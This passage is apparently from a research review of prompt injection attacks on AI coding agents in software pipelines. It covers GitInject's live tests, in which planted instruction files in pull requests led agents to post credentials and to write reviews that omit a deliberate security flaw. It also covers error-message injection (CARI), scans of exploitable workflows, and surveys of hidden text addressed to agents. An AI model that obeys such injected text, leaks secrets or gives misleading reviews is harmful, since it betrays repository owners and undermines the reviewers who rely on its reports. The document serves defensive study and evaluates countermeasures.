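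Weighing harms and benefits had the largest effect on the first turn, when the agent refused 29.8% of the time. Most of that effect disappeared after the planner reworded its requests. Successful attacks are counted cumulatively, so further attempts can only raise the success rate, but two more turns raised it by 6 percentage points without a defence and by 28 with this one. The warning was also less effective on three other models, where first-turn attack success remained between 70.6% and 78.1%.

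Lessons from earlier attacks held up better. But the researchers drew them from attacks in the four office environments, which made up most of the test, so the agent had an advantage it would lack in a new setting.

Li and colleagues also gave the planner the exact text of each warning and told it to get around it. The attack's success rate by the third turn fell by 7 to 10 points, because the planner began to argue with the warning, for example by calling the request hypothetical, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack works because the conversation flows naturally. But the planner also used the information badly. A more skilful attacker could have read the warning and kept to the original approach, so the lower success rates are weak evidence of how safe the defence is against an attacker who knows about it.

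Jiang and colleagues found that with a general safety reminder, chaining attacks still succeeded between 57.9% and 82.4% of the time, depending on the model. Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts, lowered the success rate to between 46.7% and 66.5%. The researchers paired harmful tasks with harmless ones only for other kinds of attack, so it is unknown how much this screening would disrupt ordinary work.

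Instructions had more effect on agents that reviewed a finished change. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, ten AI reviewers approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes when asked for a normal review, and 16.4% when they could also search the repository. Five reviewers told to think like a security tester approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. The smallest of these five models, a Gemma model, caught 88.4% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real pull requests.

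These reviewers saw the combined changes from all three tickets. Reviewers who see each pull request separately have a harder task, because the first two changes are not yet exploitable. Steinberg and Gal did not test an attacker who rewrites tickets to get past the security-minded reviewer.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Shah and Kathrotia's defence, CompGuard, does not depend on the agent recognising an attack. It works in five steps:

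1. Declare: each tool states which files, network addresses and settings it needs. CompGuard checks the tool's code for hidden ways to run other code and seals the declaration so that later changes are detectable.
2. Grant: when the agent calls a tool, a supervising program gives that tool a short-lived grant for what it declared. Only one grant can be active at a time. When the call ends, the supervisor cancels the grant and stops the tool's processes.
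3. Track: the supervisor labels values that look like secrets and follows them into copies, scratch files and later tool calls. It also removes them from the output that the agent reads.
4. Check: before data leaves the machine, the supervisor confirms that the user asked for an external report, that the tool declared the destination, and that the data does not derive from a secret. A change to a workflow needs a person's approval through a separate channel.
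5. Enforce: the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks access to files and network connections outside the grant, however the agent words its command.

The grants resemble Hardy's capabilities, since a tool receives authority for one call and loses it afterwards. Grants alone would not stop the credential theft in the table, because the settings checker is allowed to read the passwords and the notifier is allowed to use the network. The tracking stops the theft because the notifier's file is derived from a secret.

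The kernel also matters. Shah and Kathrotia tried a simpler defence that searched commands for forbidden text. On the 30 command injection tasks they could compare, the attack success rate rose from 56.7% to 63.3%, because the agent read the error messages and rewrote its commands until one worked. With CompGuard, none of these attacks succeeded.

CompGuard's reported block rate was 100%, meaning it caught every attack that reached a restricted action, but it acted slightly late in two runs. In one, 18 bytes of planted data reached a listener on the same machine. In the other, a script changed a settings file before CompGuard reversed the change. Counting these two runs as successful attacks, Shah and Kathrotia report an average attack success rate of 0.8% across the eight hazards.

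The checks added about 61 millionths of a second to each tool call, far less than the seconds a model takes to respond. CompGuard wrongly blocked 2 of 100 harmless developer tasks. Both involved scripts that read a test certificate and posted text from it to a status page. An earlier version, which labelled whole files as secret instead of individual settings, blocked 10% of harmless tasks. Agents solved 98% of the harmless tasks with CompGuard and 91% without it, apparently because the limits stopped them from straying from the task until they ran out of turns.

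The false-alarm figures do not cover legitimate workflow edits, which are common in deployment work and can look much like an attack. Every workflow change requires human approval, but none of the 200 harmless tasks triggered an approval request, so none of them included such an edit. Developers on a team that edits workflows every day might face many approval requests, and the benchmark does not measure how carefully they would read them.

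Shah and Kathrotia built both the benchmark and the defence, and tested CompGuard only with Gemini Flash models. They report no tests against an attacker who knew how CompGuard works and adapted to it. Persistence should help less against a kernel rule than against a warning in a prompt, but an informed attacker could look for valuable data that the labels miss. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that data might also leave through a permitted address that many websites share.

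CompGuard also supervises only the machine the agent works on. In the earlier password leak, it would have nothing to label when the agent edited the logging script, and it would not be running on the machine where the deploy job later printed the password.

### Cloud permissions and infrastructure files

No experiment with simulated tools appears to have followed a chain of steps from a repository edit through a pipeline to a deploy role. Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark includes 100 cloud tasks, but they are harmless exercises in which the agent diagnoses faults with read-only access.

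In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing cloud permissions. They gave agents 122 tools, including real ones for managing servers and databases on Alibaba Cloud, and attacked the agents with prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. Attempts to disrupt infrastructure succeeded against GPT-5 90.2% of the time when the model chose each step as it went, and 68.2% of the time when it made a plan first and then followed it.

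These attacks use outside text to trigger actions in the cloud account, so withholding destructive permissions from an agent while it reads such text would interrupt them. But the agents already had the permissions that the attacker wanted. The experiment therefore shows how readily a confused deputy misuses its own authority, not whether an agent can gain new authority by combining steps, as with the virtual machine and the administrator role.

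Other studies test infrastructure work without an attacker. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) gave agents full control of servers and asked them to repair faults in 12 tasks. An AI reviewer flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as dangerous, including destructive shortcuts. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup. A low rate of dangerous commands is weak evidence about harmful sequences, because each step in them looks acceptable on its own. Gao and colleagues plan to add managed cloud services, where access permissions would limit what an agent may change.

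*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compares seven models by running security scanners on the Terraform infrastructure files they write. The scanners can find insecure settings, but they do not test whether an agent would get a file merged and applied. A full test of the password leak would need a repository with review rules, a runner, a deploy role that can read a planted password, and a log that outsiders can open.

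## Experiments in live pipelines

GitInject (Isbarov et al., June 2026, revised later that year) comes closest to testing an agent that deploys code in a live pipeline. It runs real workflows in real GitHub repositories, where anyone can read the agent's comments. None of the workflows uses a deploy role, so the attacks reach the repository and its credentials but not a production system.

The study covers five workflows built on agents from four providers. Two use Anthropic's Claude, one to review pull requests and the other to sort issues. The third uses OpenAI's Codex to review pull requests, and the fourth uses Google's Gemini as a general assistant. The fifth uses Cline, an open-source agent that responds to comments and ran on OpenAI models in the study. All but the Gemini workflow kept the settings from the provider's published example.

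For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository and installs the workflow with the secrets it needs. It then posts the attacker's content, for example by opening a pull request, and waits while GitHub runs the workflow. Afterwards it looks for signs that the attack succeeded, such as a comment containing a credential, and deletes the repository. The researchers ran every combination of attack, workflow and model five times.

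The eleven attacks have four kinds of goal. Pairing each attack with the workflows it applies to gives 23 cases, and in 15 of them the attack worked against at least one model. Attempts to steal credentials worked in 5 of 10 cases, attempts to corrupt a review in 5 of 6, attempts to list the owner's private repositories in 1 of 3, and attempts to run up the owner's bill in all 4.

### How an outsider's file becomes guidance

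The study's central finding is that the instruction file attack outlined earlier works on real runners. The workflow fetches the code as it would look after the merge, including the outsider's instruction file, so an unmerged pull request can supply the instructions for the agent that reviews it. The outsider crosses a trust boundary when the agent's software loads that file, even though no one has accepted the change. GitHub usually protects against outside pull requests by running their code with few privileges. This does not help much here, because the attacker does not need to run any code and can use ordinary language in the file to steer an agent that already has privileges.

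Isbarov and colleagues tested whether the location of the instructions mattered by giving them to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the pull request's description instead of the instruction file. The attack succeeded only when the instructions were in the file. They attribute the difference to rank, since the agent treats the file as coming from the operator. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) complicate that explanation in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* They inspected the messages that 12 agents send to their models and found that six, including Cline, give instruction files the same rank as the system prompt. Codex and Claude Code give them the same rank as the user's messages. In those two, the extra influence probably comes from the surrounding text, such as the Claude workflow's direction to "always read and follow" the file, rather than from the file's rank.

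The remedy is still to load such files only from the trusted branch, as Anthropic already does in some places. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's managed review service takes its review instructions only from the base or default branch, and ignores them if it cannot confirm how the project protects that branch. OSV's vulnerability record *CVE 2026 47751* describes a related flaw in the Claude workflow software that let a settings file in a pull request run an attacker's code on the runner. Since version 1.0.74, the software has restored that file from the base branch before the agent starts. Isbarov and colleagues expect such fixes to overturn some of their individual results.

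### Stolen credentials

By default, the step that fetches the code also saves the job's token on the runner. In the theft attacks, the agent follows the planted instructions, finds the token and posts it in a review comment. This crosses a second trust boundary, from the runner's private files to a page anyone can read. Either not saving the token on the runner or not giving the agent tools to search for it would have prevented the theft.

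The Gemini workflow was already set not to save the token with the code, but the agent recovered a token from a temporary folder. It also obtained the project's Gemini API key, which lets programs use Google's models at the project's expense. Google's software hides this key from the commands the agent runs, but the agent found it another way. The key is more valuable than the job's token because the token expires when the job ends, while an API key normally works until someone revokes it.

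These results depend partly on who opens the pull request. When a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub withholds the repository's secrets from an ordinary workflow run. Isbarov and colleagues therefore started the Gemini workflow with a different trigger that supplies the secrets, which Google documents with a security warning. The Claude and Codex workflows kept the ordinary trigger but also need a provider's key, so they might not run on a pull request from a stranger's fork. The attacker would then need permission to create a branch in the project itself.

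In the Cline workflow, any comment that mentions the agent can start it. The agent treated text in an issue as instructions and listed the owner's private repositories in its public reply. The simplest control is to let only project members start the agent.

### Corrupted reviews

The other main group of attacks adds a flaw to the code instead of stealing anything. A pull request adds a security module that compares secret tokens unsafely, so the time each comparison takes reveals how much of a guess was correct. An attacker can then find the token in about 8,192 requests, whereas guessing it outright would be infeasible. The pull request also includes an instruction file that excludes this kind of flaw from the review.

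Claude followed the planted file exactly, reporting other, harmless problems and describing the token comparison as properly handled. In a run without the file, it found the flaw. The attacker's text had become part of the reviewer's guidance, so the flawed code could then reach the main branch with a favourable review. A second reviewer who had not read the file could have caught the flaw.

A missing warning leaves no trace in the repository, so Isbarov and colleagues could not check automatically whether these attacks had worked. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether each review had left out the flaw, and checked every verdict themselves.

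### Results by model

Every combination either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. In the table, "yes" means at least one attack of that kind succeeded against the model.

| Model | Theft through pull request or issue text | Corrupted review through pull request text | Theft through instruction file | Corrupted review through instruction file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
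| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Six of the nine models resisted all these attacks in pull request and issue text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, also resisted the instruction files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the files every time, so a team can't assume that a newer model will fix the problem. The experiment doesn't show why the two models resisted, because the models differ in training and built-in instructions as well as ability.

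The billing attack still worked on Opus 4.7. A very long pull request description made the agent write a very long answer, which cost the owner about $1.11. Even a refusal cost $0.32 in one observed run, because the agent had to process the text. A hundred such pull requests would cost a projected $32 to $111, ignoring any limits GitHub might impose.

Five runs with identical results still leave an attack's true success rate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 100% if the attack succeeds every time, and from 0% to about 43% if it always fails. So an attack that Opus 4.7 resisted in all five runs might still work in one attempt out of three, and an outsider can make many attempts by opening more pull requests.

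The results might also have depended on the attacks' exact wording. To test this, Isbarov and colleagues had another model paraphrase two of the attacks ten times each, then tried the paraphrases on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in an instruction file and failed when placed in the pull request's description. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on exact wording for this one model and workflow, although each paraphrase ran only once in each place.

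Pull request text can still be unsafe with the better models. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a different attack, through a pull request's description, that can lead an agent to merge the change without reviewing its code. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. Isbarov and colleagues also note that their own failed attacks show only that those particular attacks did not work.

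GitInject tested none of the current leading models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The nearest recent evidence is *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026). The researchers planted instruction files that discouraged safety checks, then asked agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two other models to complete code in 36 tasks. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Claude mentioned the file in its final message in about two thirds of sessions.

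This is less reassuring than it seems. With one run per task, Santos de Moura and colleagues could not distinguish a small effect from chance. Their agents were also writing code, and a general preference for fewer checks leaves an agent much to decide. A reviewer told to ignore one kind of flaw has a much simpler instruction to follow.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and accepts pull requests. They wrote the workflows for both sites themselves, using Anthropic's Claude Code. The instruction file attack worked unchanged on GitLab, which supports their view that the weakness comes from where agents get their guidance rather than from GitHub's software.

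The attacks also worked in the Hugging Face workflow, but one route produced a different result there than on both GitHub and GitLab. Platform details can therefore affect the outcome even when the agent and the attack stay the same. The study did not test GitLab's own agent, Bitbucket, Jenkins or self-hosted runners.

### Where simulators go wrong

Isbarov and colleagues used their live results to check the simulators AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They wrote ten attack tasks and combined them with five models and two jobs (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed test). Of the 100 combinations, they kept the 69 that all three simulators could represent and that had a matching live result. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of these combinations and failed in the other 55.

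AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 channels that succeeded live (71.4%). In most of these tasks, the attacker wants something that exists only on a real runner, such as a saved token or a tool that is already logged in. The simulated agent may obey the attacker completely, but its search returns nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack.

The opposite error occurs when a real runner has a barrier that the simulator lacks. In one task, the agent reads a token from its environment, and in another it sends data to an outside server. Both can succeed in a simulator, but on the live runners a sandbox removed the token and network rules blocked the connection.

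GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate possible attacks, one of which begins with a failing test in a pull request. An agent that repairs tests takes further instructions from the error log, adds flawed code to an unreviewed branch and moves the label of an existing release to that version. Anyone who relied on the label would then receive the unreviewed code.

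The attack succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The agent never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out the pull request details that the workflow requires when a fork is involved. Someone with permission to push to the repository could still use the attack, unless the project forbade the agent to move release labels.

The 71.4% figure should not be used to correct success rates from other simulated experiments, because it depends on which tasks Isbarov and colleagues chose. Six of the ten tasks rely on things that only a real runner contains. Even for these ten tasks, the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 14 successes, and the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 88%.

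The first version of the study had a similar miss rate, 71.2%, but reported 80 live successes among the 100 combinations. Removing 31 combinations can't reduce 80 successes to 14, so many of the live results must also have changed between the versions. The explanation for the simulators' errors doesn't depend on these counts, but the exact rate is somewhat uncertain.

### What each countermeasure leaves open

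Isbarov and colleagues worked out which attacks a project could stop by changing its workflow and how much ordinary use it would lose by doing so. The table is based on their analysis of what each attack needs, and its last row combines the separate controls.

| Countermeasure | What it stops | What remains | Cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not keep the job's token on the runner | Theft of the saved token through pull request text | Theft of other credentials, corrupted reviews, inflated bills | None |
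| Remove the agent's access to shell commands | The tested thefts through instruction files | Corrupted reviews, and misuse of any tool the agent keeps | High if the agent needs those commands |
| Combine these two controls | The tested thefts through pull requests | Corrupted reviews | The same |
| Remove instruction files from the pull request before the review | Attacks through the files removed | Attacks through pull request text or other settings files | The agent can't review changes to those files |
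| Run the agent only for trusted authors | Attacks by outsiders | Attacks by trusted authors or through their accounts | Outsiders get no automated review |
| Limit the length of the input | The largest bill from one pull request | Bills from many smaller ones | Large, legitimate changes get no review |
| Require a maintainer to approve each run | Every attack, until someone approves the run | Every attack, once someone has approved it | Reviews wait for a person |
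| Let the agent comment but not merge | Automatic merging after a corrupted review | Misleading comments and stolen credentials | A person has to merge |
| Use the full combination | Most attacks by outsiders | Trusted authors, and corrupted reviews that convince the person who merges | Little of the automation is left for outside contributions |

A one-line change stops the workflow from keeping the token, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, with or without an agent. It offers limited protection, since the Gemini workflow already had this setting and still lost a token and a key. Removing shell commands protects against more because it stops the theft even after the agent has accepted the planted instructions. The researchers consider these two controls together the minimum for a workflow that reviews outside contributions.

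Neither control helps against a corrupted review. The agent does its job of reading the code and writing a comment, and it uses no tool that a workflow could reasonably forbid. The harm comes from a sentence missing from the comment, which no rule about commands or credentials can detect. A person who reads the review sees a competent report with some minor criticisms.

Blocking instruction files is hard to do reliably because the agent's provider decides which files count as instructions, and the list keeps growing. During the study, it expanded from plain text files to custom commands and custom tools written as code. Isbarov and colleagues did not test attacks through these newer types, but a filter that removes only text files would miss them. Skipping pull requests that contain only an instruction file also fails, because the attacker can include an ordinary code change.

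Agents could also learn to ignore suspicious guidance, but real projects have unusual rules, and some send certain code to a separate security team. An agent that could disregard the owner's file would be less useful, and one that follows it needs a way to verify who wrote it. The remaining options are to restrict who can start the agent or to keep a person in charge of the merge. The second option works only if that person examines the code independently, because the attacker has altered the agent's review.

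### Misleading feedback from a running service

Agents in a pipeline also read error messages from services that other teams or companies run. *CARI* (Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection; Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who controls such a service can steer another developer's agent through these messages. The service's owner may report errors but has no rights over the developer's files or credentials. An agent that follows harmful repair advice in an error message lets the attacker affect those files or credentials anyway.

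In the experiment, an agent had to find out why a test failed in a small to-do application, which the researchers wrote in four programming languages. When the agent called the attacker's service, the service returned an error with advice that served the attacker. Of the ten attacks, one trapped the agent in pointless retries, five collected or sent out information such as keys, and four changed the developer's system, for instance by installing a package or adding a login key. The credentials were fake, and no data left the test environment.

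Fu and colleagues tested five models, with 15 trials of each combination, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest success rate (86.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest (99.0%). The programming language made hardly any difference. These trials used a simple research agent that could run any command without approval. Limits on which credentials it could read and where it could send data would have interrupted the theft attacks, even if the agent had believed the advice.

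Fu and colleagues then put identical text in three places, using three of the attacks, and made sure the agent read it each time.

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log about the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error in response to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

As in GitInject, the same text had very different effects depending on how it reached the agent. This may be partly because the researchers wrote it as advice about a failure, which looks more natural in an error message than in a document.

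Commercial agents were more resistant than the research agent. On the Python version of the application, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, and 58.7% against Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against the research agent running the same models, they succeeded 84.7% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. Both products completely blocked two attacks, changing file permissions and adding a login key. But when Fu and colleagues described the same actions in more general terms, these attacks succeeded between 33.3% and 46.7% of the time, so the products had apparently been reacting partly to the wording.

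Unlike a planted file, a running service can also repeat its advice each time the agent tries again. In the retry attack, this continued for up to 100 rounds. Successful attacks of that length used about 12 million tokens on average, compared with about 6,000 for the normal task. A step limit would have ended the loop, but the research agent had none. In another test, the agent copied the harmful advice into a new test file. The file misled a fresh agent, which copied the advice again. The advice persisted through all five handovers with each of the three models tested.

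Fu and colleagues tried two defences that work through the agent's instructions, and gave the agent similar but legitimate tasks to measure the cost.

| Defence | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about unsafe messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning about unsafe messages | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
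| List of forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The list stopped most attacks but also blocked much of the legitimate work. For example, neither model would add a legitimate deployment key, because the action resembles adding an attacker's key. The retry attack was an exception, because a ban on long, prescribed retry loops prevented it completely without affecting the matching legitimate task. The ban could separate the two because the legitimate task rebuilds something once, while the attack rebuilds it a hundred times.

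For most of the other attacks, whether an action is harmful depends on who asked for it, which a list of forbidden actions does not specify. Fu and colleagues suggest recording which team's component produced each message and limiting what that message can lead the agent to do. An error from a backend service could then influence how the agent calls the service, but not which keys it reads on the developer's machine. They have not built or tested such a system, and they do not expect the attacks' success rates to be the same in larger projects with stricter access controls.

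## Surveys of public repositories

The experiments so far used repositories that researchers set up themselves. Surveys of public repositories estimate how many real projects use similar agents, how many leave those agents open to outsiders, and how often anyone tries to exploit them.

### How many workflows use an agent

Most workflows run an agent through an action, a reusable component that the workflow file refers to by name. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI action. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, an undated report from a security company, gives a lower figure of over 12,000 public workflows for the Claude action, and a study from May 2026 collected only 5,212. The search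 methods may differ, so the differences between these counts don't measure growth.

A workflow that references an action is not necessarily open to attack by outsiders. The file may be an abandoned copy, the workflow may run only when a maintainer starts it, or the job may lack permissions useful to an attacker. According to Wiz, the Claude and Codex actions run by default only for users and bots with write access, whereas Google's Gemini action and several others leave that check to whoever writes the workflow.

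Records of runs show more about how projects use agents. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that converts a developer's plain-language description of a recurring task into a workflow file. The study found 25,014 such files in 5,051 repositories, but only 6,040 of these files had non-empty logs from the 90 days to 21 September. The others may not have run or may have skipped every job.

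Of the 6,040 workflows with logs, 79% ran on a schedule at least once. Issues triggered only 5%, ordinary pull request events 6%, and comments on issues or pull requests 3%. Scheduled workflows can still be exposed to attack. Google's example of a scheduled workflow for sorting issues read whatever strangers had written since the last run, and it had an exploitable flaw until Google fixed it.

### Following outside text through a workflow

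In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured exposure by analysing what workflow files do. They define agentic workflow injection as a flaw that lets an outsider's text enter a model's prompt and then influence what the workflow does. They assume an attacker who can open issues and pull requests and post comments, but cannot change workflow files, repository settings or secrets.

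The study first characterised 1,033 actions, mostly from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace. Of these, 160 run an agent with tools, 572 make a plain call to a language model, and 301 do not use a language model. Only 21 actions (2%) have a setting that restricts who can start them. This figure understates how common protection is, because the Claude and Codex actions are among the 21 and appear in up to 43% of the workflows in the study.

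The researchers then scanned 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories with a program that works in five steps:

1. Mark the outside text: the program labels issue titles and bodies, pull request descriptions, comments, branch names and commit messages that an outsider could have written.
2. Trace it: the program maps how values move through the workflow, for example from an issue's body into a prompt.
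3. Follow it through the model: if a prompt contains outside text, the program treats the model's whole answer as open to the outsider's influence.
4. Look for an effect: the program keeps a path if the outside text reaches an agent with tools, or if a later step uses the model's answer to run a command or change something.
5. Remove guarded paths: the program discards a path if an access check would keep the outsider from using it.

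Two kinds of check count in step 5. Some are settings of the action itself, such as a list of users who may start it. Others are conditions in the workflow, such as requiring the author to belong to the project, a maintainer to add a label, or someone to approve the run. A list that admits everyone does not count, nor does telling the model in the prompt to ignore injected instructions.

In one example, from OpenAI's Codex repository, a workflow ran whenever anyone opened an issue. It gave the issue's title and body to Codex and asked for suitable labels, which a second job then applied. The issue's author could influence the agent directly and, through the labels it returned, the second job, which had permission to edit issues. Restricting who could start the agent would have limited who could influence it, and accepting only labels from a fixed list would have limited what it could pass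 to the second job.

### Flaws in 496 workflows

The program found a path from outside text to a possible effect in 881 workflows. A check, usually in the action's own settings, blocked the path in 362 of them (41%). Wang and colleagues manually reviewed the other 519 and judged 496 of them, in 440 repositories, to be exploitable under their threat model. That is 3.7% of the workflows they scanned.

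| Pattern | Confirmed cases | Trust boundary | Control that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text reaches an agent with tools | 103 (20.8%) | Outsider's text to the agent's permissions | Start the agent only for trusted users, and remove tools it does not need |
| A later step acts on the model's answer | 419 (84.5%) | Model's answer to a script with the job's permissions | Accept only answers from a fixed list or in a strict format |

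The two patterns overlap in 26 cases. The outside text came from an issue in 86.5% of cases, from a pull request's title or description in 10.1%, from a comment or review in 4.8%, and from branch or commit details in 3.6%. Some workflows had more than one source.

The flaws are very unevenly distributed among the actions:

| Action | Workflows that use it | Confirmed cases | Cases per 100 workflows | Built-in check on who starts it |
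|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4 | No |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7 | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Code base action | 227 | 20 | 8.8 | No |
| OpenAI's Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 | Yes |

Almost four fifths of the cases involve AI Inference, which makes a plain model call and has no agent tools by default. The danger there comes from the script that uses the model's answer. Agents with tools account for only 103 cases, or fewer than 1% of the workflows in the study. The two actions with built-in checks have the lowest rates, which suggests that safe defaults matter, although projects also use the actions for different jobs.

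Part of the concentration arose because projects copied a GitHub template. The template summarised each new issue and inserted the model's answer directly into a command, so an outsider who influenced the answer could run commands on the runner. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but this did not change existing copies, and 93 of the 519 reported workflows still contained the older version.

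An exploitable flaw can be minor. About 79% of the confirmed cases allow changes through GitHub's interfaces, from adding a label or posting a comment to more serious edits. 62% give access to commands or other tools, and 16% give access to files. Wang and colleagues do not report how many cases lead to a deployment.

Some of the affected workflows are probably inactive. Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown, and 156 of those were in repositories with no stars (users' bookmarks) and no successful workflow runs. The researchers gave priority to the other 187, but 102 of these were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw. The researchers formally reported the remaining 85 and had received 26 responses when they published, with 24 cases accepted or fixed.

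### What the scan could have missed

Of the program's 519 reports, 496 were correct, a precision of 95.6%. This figure does not measure how many flaws the program missed, because it covers only the workflows the program reported.

To look for flaws their program had missed, Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners and sampled 100 reports from each that the program had not made. Of these 400 reports, 13 identified real flaws. The four scanners made roughly 2,000 to 5,800 such reports in total, depending on how much they overlap. If about 3% of them were real, as in the sample, the program missed some 65 to 190 flaws that another scanner had flagged. But the more common flaws involve a model's answer passing into a later step, which none of the four scanners traces, so the sample could not reveal many missed flaws of that kind.

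Text can also reach an agent without appearing in the workflow file. Wang and colleagues recommend giving an agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads what a stranger wrote, and a program that examines workflow files may not detect the connection. The researchers' list of sources also omits agent instruction files in a pull request. Attacks through these files worked against most of the models in GitInject's live tests.

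Some of the checks that the program accepted may be weaker than they look. Wiz found that when a project allowed bots to start the Claude or Codex action, the action identified a bot by its name without checking whether the project had given it access. An outsider could therefore get past the check with their own bot. OpenAI has since changed its action, and Anthropic has clarified its documentation.

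### Hidden text addressed to AI

An exposed repository is compromised only if someone attacks it. Microsoft (2026) reported seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use several companies' AI tools, but did not say how many. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) counted attempts that use text invisible on GitHub's web page but present in the source that an agent reads.

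The sample contained 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. It included all of the approximately 95 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, and the rest came from an incomplete archive going back to August 2025. The survey also covered the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million repositories with the most stars.

About 4.9 million of the issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI. In 60% of these, all the hidden text came from the project's template, which GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. Nakibly and Babo excluded those, reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, from 435 repositories. They classed a text as an attack if it tried to turn another party's agent against that party's interests.

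| Use of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers steering their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Changing what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A request for a code review in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A rule that agents must not edit the section meant for a person |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | Text asking an agent that sorts issues to reveal its credentials |

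The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual review found that only 32 were. Many of the others were commands that developers had written for their own agents. Without the review, the study would have greatly overstated the amount of hostile text.

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal credentials, 16 were attempts to make an agent do something else for the attacker, and 8 were attempts to falsify an agent's decision. A single account was responsible for 11 of them, posting the same bait in its own repositories for any agent that worked there. Another four were in README files. When Nakibly and Babo checked again in November, the hidden text was still in place in 34 of the 43, partly because closing an issue does not remove its text.

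The 43 attacks were also tested on five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instructions. The fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna, carried them out fully or partly in 8 cases (19%). Each model gave only one response per attack, so the results show that some of the attacks can work but don't establish how often they would succeed in a real project.

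Developers' use of hidden text to steer their own agents grew from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests between June and September. Five projects were responsible for 56% of this use. The practice is harmless in itself, but it creates a new trust boundary because anyone who can comment can write the same kind of message. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden messages that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If an agent or script acts on such a message without checking who wrote it, an outsider could forge one and move a change closer to deployment. The researchers did not test whether these projects check the author, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real messages.

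Removing all hidden comments before an agent reads an item stopped every attack in the test, but would also delete the messages that projects rely on. Nakibly and Babo suggest filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text only from the project's own members and bots.

### What public code leaves out

None of these surveys covers private repositories, where companies keep much of the code they deploy. Fewer strangers can write there, so attacks through issues should be harder. But agents in private repositories may have access to more valuable systems, and they can still read outside text from customer reports or software packages. The rate for private code could therefore be higher or lower than the public rate of 3.7%.

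A workflow file also reveals little about what a cloud identity may do. It can show that a job logs in to Amazon's or Google's cloud, but the identity's permissions are stored in the cloud account. The same login could allow a job to read one file or delete a production database. The file may also name a secret without showing its value or what it unlocks. Rules about merging and approving deployments are usually in the repository's settings, where a search of its files won't find them.

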